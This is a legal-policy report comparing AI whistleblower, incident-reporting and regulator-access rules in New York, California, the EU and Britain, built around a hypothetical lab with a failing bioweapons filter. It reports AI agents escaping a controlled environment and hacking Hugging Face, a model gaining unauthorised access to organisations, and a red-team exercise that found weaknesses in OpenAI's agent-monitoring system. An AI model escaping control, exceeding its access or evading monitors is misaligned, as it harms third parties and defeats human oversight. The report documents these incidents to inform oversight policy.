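New York's legislature passed a stricter law than California's in June 2025, but later amendments removed most of the differences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In her memorandum, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the act's main text with one modelled on California's SB 53.

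The earlier text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have produced much more technical evidence. A developer would have had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The Attorney General could have demanded the safety protocol, redacted only where federal law required it. A "safety incident" could include the critical failure of a technical control if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk, so Fernhill might have had to report the failing filter within 72 hours. The amended definition, like California's, would not normally include a filter that failed in a test and harmed nobody.

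The earlier text also prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The loss of that rule may be the most important change for insiders. Under it, an engineer who thought Fernhill was about to release a dangerous model would have suspected a violation from the danger alone, and the federal immunity could have covered her warning. Under the amended act, she has to find a false statement or a broken promise.

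The two laws now compare as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to believe, that one occurred |
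| Schedule for summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to |
| Power to add reporting duties by regulation | No general power | Yes |
| Trade secrets when the state shares reports | State must "strongly consider" the risk | Office may consider the risk |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
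| Protection for insiders in the act | Section 1107.1 | None |

New York's power to make rules could matter more than its shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to ask for test records again, though a developer might argue that the legislature deliberately dropped that requirement. Large developers must also file a statement naming someone who will answer the office's questions, and pay the office's running costs. Cooley adds that the department already has experience with cyber incident reports from the financial companies it regulates.

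### New York's Labor Law 740

A whistleblower section in an early draft of the RAISE Act would have protected staff who told their employer or the Attorney General about a "substantial risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025). Lawmakers deleted the section before passing the bill in June 2025, although Cooley attributes its removal to the 2026 amendments. The section was removed because the office of Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, believed that New York labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025).

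He was largely right about retaliation. Section 740 of the Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) protects a worker who reports an activity she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She does not have to suspect a violation or predict 50 deaths. The section also covers former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own. A worker can report to almost any public body, including Congress, a federal agency, California's Office of Emergency Services or New York's new AI office.

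Suppose the contractor who attacked Fernhill's safeguards works from Brooklyn. Section 740 would probably protect her for sending the memo to the new office, although California's law would not cover her. If she sent only the bioweapons score, she would need to connect it to something Fernhill is doing, such as preparing to release the model, because the section covers an employer's "activity, policy or practice".

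She would first have to tell a supervisor and give Fernhill a reasonable chance to correct the problem, neither of which section 1107.1 requires. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, a reasonable fear that the company will destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will do nothing. If Fernhill's managers received the memo weeks ago and still plan to release the model, the last exception probably applies.

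If Fernhill retaliates, she has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, for willful violations, punitive damages. But the section, unlike California's, does not require the company to prove its innocent explanation by clear and convincing evidence, and a court can order her to pay Fernhill's legal fees if her case had no basis.

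Section 740 has no equivalent to California's ban on contracts that silence employees, and it gives no immunity from trade secret claims. A bill that New York's legislature passed in May 2026 might help with contracts by limiting agreements that waive employees' rights under the Labor Law. Shea, Tomezsko and Desruisseaux (2026) report in *New York State Legislature Passes Anti-Waiver of Employment Rights Act* that the bill was awaiting delivery to Governor Hochul at the end of that month.

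### Reports and enforcement so far

California has not yet published any official figures. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on reports from covered employees. Both will publish only anonymised totals and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets.

In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be of more than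 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta used the state's investigative power to seek evidence. He announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In mid-November he sued the company. His office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). It also alleges that the company is a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California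 AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)). The case illustrates that the state can demand records about an incident that a company had no duty to report.

The incidents also increased pressure to change the law. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, views SB 53 favourably as a first step but concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

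A week later the state released its recommendations, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises. They would widen incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The state would also set baseline safety standards, which would strengthen insiders' position because an engineer could compare a finding with a public standard instead of with what her employer chose to promise. The recommendations are not yet law, but Newsom has signed two related bills, SB 813 on independent organisations that verify AI systems and AB 1405 on a state registry of AI auditors.

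AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override the state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Cooley advised developers that the California and New York laws would stand until Congress or a court acted. If Congress overrode the states' safety duties without replacing them, an engineer could no longer report a developer's breach of its safety framework as a suspected violation in itself. The 2016 immunity would again protect her only if she suspected a lie to investors or customers, or a breach of some other law.

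## The European Union and the United Kingdom, 1998 to 2026

In the European Union, an engineer who reports a breach of EU law to the authorities can include trade secrets in her report, and her NDA cannot stop her. The EU also has a regulator with express power to demand developers' records and test their models. Britain has no such regulator, but a 1998 act protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

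### The two directives

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 required each member state's law to give companies similar rights against the theft of their secrets. But under the directive's second chapter, a court must dismiss a claim against a person who disclosed a secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" if she acted to protect the general public interest.

"Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" seem to cover more than illegal acts. An engineer could argue that releasing a model with a filter known to fail is misconduct even if no law forbids it. The exception also does not limit her to disclosing to officials. But if Fernhill sued her, she would have to convince a court of her purpose, and the European Parliament's summary of the directive refers to "directly relevant" misconduct and good faith. The exception also does not protect her from being fired.

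The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers fewer subjects but protects people much more fully. It applies when a person has reasonable grounds to believe her information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the fields the directive lists. Its sixth chapter, *Protection Measures* (2020), makes her report lawful even if it contains trade secrets. If her employer sues her over the secrets or her NDA, she can ask the court to dismiss the case, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe the report was necessary to reveal the breach. Her motives do not matter, whereas the American immunity requires her to disclose the secret "solely" to report or investigate a violation.

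The directive also settles many questions about copying that American courts decide case by case. A reporter is not liable for obtaining the information unless she committed a separate crime in doing so, as eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* explains. For example, the directive's preamble says she may copy documents and take them off the premises even if her contract forbids it, or open files she does not normally use in her work. Hacking into a server would usually be a crime, so she would still be liable for that.

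If an employer dismisses or demotes a worker after she makes a report, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Under Article 24, neither contracts nor company policies can waive her rights under the directive. Article 23 requires member states to penalise anyone who hinders a report or brings a vexatious lawsuit against the person who made it. The directive contains all four kinds of protection that American law spreads across many statutes.

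The contractor whom Fernhill hired to attack its safeguards would also qualify, because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Unlike the American immunity, the directive protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or when the person reporting reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest.

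### How the AI Act fits in

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to reports that the Act has been infringed. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces the one-sentence provision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had warned that the directive's protection would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

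Protection may also be uneven across member states. An engineer would normally rely on her own country's version of the directive, and according to a guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site about the AI Act, some member states may be slow to extend their laws to cover the act. An engineer in one of those countries could argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of an EU regulation, which needs no national law to take effect, but she might have to make that argument in court after losing her job.

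### Dangers that break no EU law

The largest gap in the Whistleblower Directive, which resembles the one in the American immunity, is that it protects reports of breaches but not reports of dangers as such. Its definition of a breach is fairly broad and includes conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without violating their wording. A person can also report a reasonable suspicion, or a breach that has not yet happened but very probably will.

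The AI Act narrows the gap for the most capable models because it makes managing their dangers a legal duty. It places extra duties on companies that provide a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from its advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so Fernhill's model easily qualifies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists four duties, which are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders.

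In California, an engineer usually has to show that the memo conflicts with something Fernhill promised or told the public. In the EU, she can argue that Fernhill is failing to mitigate a systemic risk because its filter lets through questions about dangerous pathogens, whatever the company promised. Fernhill could answer that its other safeguards reduce the risk enough, and the act sets no numerical standard for deciding whether they do. But she needs only reasonable grounds, and two engineers' written finding that the filter fails would be good evidence that she has them.

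Fernhill has a stronger argument before it releases its model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If Fernhill used the model only in its own laboratory and never offered it in Europe, the memo would probably not reveal a breach.

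The exemption is already in dispute. The Commission is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic over an incident the same summer in which its model gained unauthorised access to three organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers argue that the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The Commission could reply that an agent attacking real companies is operating in real-world conditions. But the act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these attacks, so that reply is not conclusive.

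The lawyers' argument is much weaker once a company releases the model. The European Commission interprets the act as requiring companies to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before placing them on the EU market. After the release, earlier tests are evidence of whether the company did so. Fernhill's engineer therefore has a stronger case if the company has set a date for a European launch and does not plan to repair the filter first, because she could report that a breach is very likely.

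Some member states protect more kinds of reports than the directive requires. Ireland's law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, and France's protects people who report a threat to the general interest. In those countries the engineer might not need to connect the memo to the AI Act.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

The AI Office opened its reporting channel in November 2025. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose model can use the channel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the whistleblower is. This is valuable for technical reports, because the first description of a failing filter will rarely contain everything a tester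 needs.

The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the matter. It then has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to describe what it has done, according to eucrim. California's law sets no such deadlines for the Attorney General.

Anonymity protects the engineer only as long as Fernhill cannot work out who wrote the report. If Fernhill identifies her, the directive still protects her from retaliation, provided she met its conditions when she reported.

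### Demands for documents and access to models

Under Article 91, the AI Office can, without waiting for an insider, require a provider to hand over the documentation that the act obliges it to keep and "any additional information" necessary to judge whether it is complying. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the office must explain the legal basis and purpose of its request and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the office asked for all tests of Fernhill's safeguards and Fernhill left out the memo, the omission could itself be an infringement that an engineer could report.

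Article 92 allows the office to test a model itself, either to judge compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to source code and access through an API, the interface other software uses to send questions to a model, but not access to weights.

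The European Commission filled that gap in July 2026. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), expressly include access to model weights and to the computers that host the model. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company turn off logging of their activity, to the extent that the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. With logging off, Fernhill could not learn which questions officials had asked and adjust its filter to block only those. Officials could examine the weights on Fernhill's computers, because the rules do not require them to take the weights away.

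The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider any contract that an expert had with the provider during the previous twelve months, so it may exclude some of the people who know a model best. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to keep information confidential, including trade secrets and source code, except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An authority could argue that this exception lets it disclose a secret to reveal serious wrongdoing, though the wording leaves the limits unclear. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a layered design in which the most sensitive information goes to a small audience under confidentiality,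 while the public receives only a summary of the training data. This design largely avoids the American dispute over whether disclosure takes a company's property.

A company facing a possible fine also cannot keep information secret merely by marking it confidential. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can require the company to justify its claim for each document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not respond, the Commission may treat the document as containing no secrets. It can also disclose a genuine secret if an overriding interest justifies disclosure, after giving the owner a chance to object. Hattingh wanted a comparable review of the redactions that developers make under California's SB 53. However, the European procedure applies to the Commission's case files, not to the safety documents a company publishes.

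### What changed in 2026

The provisions on documents and model access were in the original 2024 act, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect a few days earlier, did not change either article. It added separate powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on AI models. If the same company develops the model and the system, the AI Office is now usually the only authority that enforces the act against that system.

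For those systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets officials inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to keep data. An engineer could then explain the memo to an inspector who asked about it, without having volunteered the information. Her company would have to submit to the inspection or face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover.

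These powers would help only indirectly with Fernhill's filter. An inspection must concern the act's rules on systems, such as its ban on certain harmful practices, and those rules do not generally cover help with biological weapons. But the AI Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the act, including enforcing the rules on models. It can enter only premises in the EU, so it can't inspect Fernhill's headquarters in San Francisco.

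All known uses of the new powers so far are requests for information. The first round, in August, went to more than 30 companies, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler notes that companies whose models pose systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the office documents voluntarily after the summer's incidents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

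The Commission has also threatened stronger action. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The July rules also let the Commission urgently keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests an infringement. A report on Fernhill's filter could therefore lead to an order to fix it or stop the launch. California's officials may have no power to issue such an order.

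The office's small staff may limit how often it uses these powers. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is few people to read the answers of more than 30 companies and test models, so a precise tip from an insider could save them a lot of work.

### Britain's law on reporting danger

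Britain passed its Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998, after inquiries into several disasters, including the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, found that staff had known of dangers beforehand. The act added whistleblower rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They protect a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem, including that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered".

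That wording largely closes the gap left by the American immunity and the EU directive. The worker does not need to suspect a violation of any law, or to expect more than 50 casualties as California's danger rule requires. "Worker" also covers many agency staff and contractors, but not a person who runs an independent business with Fernhill as a client.

Section 43J voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that the term would prevent her from making a protected disclosure. It therefore applies to settlements and exit agreements as well as employment contracts. But like an American anti-waiver clause, it imposes no fine on a company for using such a term.

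The act gives no express immunity from a claim over confidential information, so the worker would also rely on a judge-made defence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication in the public interest, although the documents did not show any wrongdoing by the company. Fernhill's memo is very similar, since it is also an internal document that casts doubt on a safety product. A confidential report to an official would be easier to defend than publication in a newspaper.

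The difficulty in Britain is finding the right recipient. A worker can most easily claim protection for telling her employer or her lawyer. She can also go to a "prescribed person", a body on a list that ministers maintain, if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit. In 2025 the list included the Health and Safety Executive but not the AI Security Institute. The Executive deals with dangers to the public from people's work, so it might count as a recipient for the memo, but it mainly regulates workplaces.

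A worker who writes to the institute can still be protected, under stricter conditions. She must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Unless the problem is "exceptionally serious", she must also have raised the matter before, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. A filter that fails to block help with biological weapons could be serious enough. A court would probably find it more reasonable to tell a specialist government institute than a newspaper.

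Ministers could remove this uncertainty by adding the institute to the list, which does not require a new act of Parliament. Fernhill could also address it by authorising staff, in its own reporting procedure, to contact the institute. The law would then treat such a report as if the worker had made it to Fernhill.

If Fernhill dismissed her, an employment tribunal could award compensation without the cap that applies to ordinary unfair dismissals. If she applied within seven days, she could also ask the tribunal to keep her contract in force until it decided the case. However, the institute cannot use her report as the AI Office could, because it has no statutory power to demand the memo or access to the model.

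### The test items in Europe, Britain and the United States

The table assumes that an insider sends each item in confidence to a suitable official in the country or region where she works, and that Fernhill's model is on sale there or soon will be.

| | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memo** | Protected if she reasonably believes that Fernhill is failing to mitigate a systemic risk | Protected as evidence of danger, if she chooses the right recipient | Immune from a trade secret claim only if she suspects a violation of law |
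| **Bioweapons score** | Protected if it suggests a breach, such as a missing safeguard | Weaker alone, since she must show that someone is likely to be in danger | Immune only if it suggests a violation, such as a false statement |
| **Weights** | Probably not protected, but the AI Office can demand access itself | Hard to justify as reasonable | Immunity could cover the disclosure, but copying the file could make her liable |

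The score is weaker than the memo in all three places, so an engineer does best to send both.

How much European law helps her depends heavily on where she works. If she works at Fernhill's headquarters in San Francisco, she can use the AI Office's channel because she has a professional connection to a provider of a general-purpose model. But the federal immunity covers reports to American officials, not foreign ones, and a California court hearing Fernhill's trade secret claim would have no obvious reason to apply an EU directive. A colleague in Paris could send the same memo through the same channel with far less risk.

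The San Francisco engineer could reduce her risk by leaving out the secret and telling the AI Office only to ask Fernhill for the results of a filter test it ran in a particular week. The office could then demand the memo from Fernhill, though her tip might still breach her NDA.

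## Outside evaluators, voluntary government testing and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Some AI developers agree to let outsiders examine their models and internal records. These evaluators can learn as much about a danger as an employee can. But legislators wrote most American whistleblower laws for employees who report to managers or officials, so the laws are poorly suited to cases where an employee talks to an evaluator or an evaluator wants to talk to a regulator.

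### What the agreements provide

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It says it has tried out risk assessments with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, but it is a private organisation with no public powers.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

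Each evaluator that receives secrets this way is another place from which they can leak. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by allowing either a short test or months of access to its offices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further on 12 September and promised evaluators the same access as an employee. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds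 Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge does not necessarily break the law. If Fernhill signed the accord and then hid the memo about its failing filter from evaluators, an engineer could not claim the 2016 federal immunity merely by reporting a breach of the accord. She would have a better case under California's SB 53, which requires a large developer's published framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If Fernhill's framework promised to share every safeguard test with evaluators, hiding the memo could violate that law.

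Government testing in the United States and Britain also depends on the developer's consent. In August 2024, the predecessor of CAISSI, the federal testing centre, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. NIST's announcement did not include the text of the agreements. Britain has published memorandums of understanding with both companies, but these set out general aims, not the conditions for testing a particular model. The American and British institutes published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, so the arrangements allow them to publish some results. The public documents do not show whether the testers may give an unpublished finding to an enforcement agency. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold for including a model in the federal cyber assessment is classified.

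General law supplies some of the missing terms. The Trade Secrets Act binds the American testers, who are federal employees. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act generally exempts information that a public body received in confidence. If CAISI's scientists reproduced Fernhill's bioweapons score, they could not order the company to act on it, and Fernhill could decline to submit its next model. A tester that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation therefore has a reason to be cautious about passing findings to an agency that might punish them.

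### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff saw internal data on training, computing power and staff numbers, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

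METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions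 were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's reason matches the purpose of trade secret law, since a rival could use information about training to improve its own models. It is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a regulator in confidence.

Readers can still check part of the work. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By this measure, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outside statisticians can dispute those choices but cannot verify the scores of unreleased models, which make a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating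 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

METR also read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models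 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public wording may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two. But an official who read only the public version would not have known how close to two the company's estimate was. Because METR was allowed to publish the comparison, officials now know that the private version is worth requesting.

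Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Anthropic's right to redact comes from its arrangement with METR, and a private arrangement cannot block a valid subpoena to either organization. Anthropic would risk disclosure, because Congress might not keep the evidence secret and the Constitution protects its members from lawsuits over what they reveal in debate.

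### METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, tested the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI gave them its internal code, the monitor's instructions and settings, internal documents, and interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers.

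They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. On 22 October METR published an account of the exercise, which had found several new weaknesses in the system as it existed on and before 21 July. METR called the exercise a pilot of deep access, not an attempt at full public transparency, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked that claim.

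The 61 pages, like the exact sequence of questions that defeats Fernhill's filter, are too dangerous to publish while any weakness remains. An official with secure systems could still use them to check whether OpenAI's repairs worked. The public account makes this easier by revealing that the report exists. Without needing METR's permission, the EU's AI Office could ask OpenAI for the report if it bears on the company's duties under the AI Act, and California's Attorney General could subpoena it if it is relevant to his case.

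Companies have withheld much less in other cases. In August, after two of its staff and a Redwood contractor had spent six days at OpenAI, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the agents that hacked Hugging Face. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from items the text identifies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains a similar statement. Readers can learn from these statements when evidence is missing, but not necessarily whether a company had good reason to remove it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, states that METR had not assessed whether leaving out the non-public evidence was appropriate.

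Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to undermine human control. Unlike financial auditors, AI risk auditors have few established standards to apply, and researchers cannot develop them without seeing the evidence. This is a strong argument for publishing test methods and results, though not instructions for defeating a safeguard. It also applies to regulators, since officials who received the evidence in secret would lack settled methods too, and would have fewer colleagues to correct their mistakes.

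### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not identify the information or the organisation. The Journal later named the researchers as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

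The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for dismissing him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

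OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but it still did not specify what the researchers had shared. The two accounts still conflicted when EconoTimes published *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) on 23 October.

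No court has ruled on the dismissals. If California law applies, the researchers generally have three years to sue for retaliation under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can be allowed to talk to an evaluator but not to share every document. A court would need to see OpenAI's instructions to its staff about what they could tell METR, which neither side has made public.

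### Whether the law protects speaking to METR

Suppose METR is working inside Fernhill, and the company's safety tester shows the memo to METR's team. Her best defence is that Fernhill consented. Disclosure with the owner's consent is not misappropriation of a trade secret, and an employee who answers an evaluator's questions on her employer's instructions does not breach her NDA. She should therefore ask for those instructions in writing.

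If she went beyond her instructions, most of the statutes would not protect her. The 2016 immunity would cover her only if she gave METR the memo to pass on to an official, and she would need evidence of that plan, such as a message asking METR to forward it.

Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom a covered employee can report. Section 1102.5 does not either, but it does forbid employers to punish someone because they believe she may disclose information to a government agency. If Fernhill dismissed the tester because it feared that METR would lead her to a regulator, she might have a claim. The SEC's rule protects communication with SEC staff, so it would not cover talking to METR. METR also does not appear to be among the outside authorities to which OpenAI's policy lets staff report.

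A less obvious argument relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed developers such as Anthropic when they report fraud to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An evaluator such as METR might fit that description if the company has invited it to investigate an incident. The company would answer that METR is independent and unpaid, and therefore does not work for it. Even if the argument succeeded, the Act would not protect an employee who reported danger but not fraud.

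The uncertain common-law privilege could cover a disclosure to METR, because it is not limited to disclosures to officials. The argument for it is stronger for a short description of the filter's failure than for a full test log, and the privilege would not protect her job.

The law is clearer in Britain, where a company can protect staff who speak to METR by naming METR in its reporting procedure, just as it could name the AI Security Institute. An American employee can cite the same procedure as evidence that the company consented, but it gives her no statutory right.

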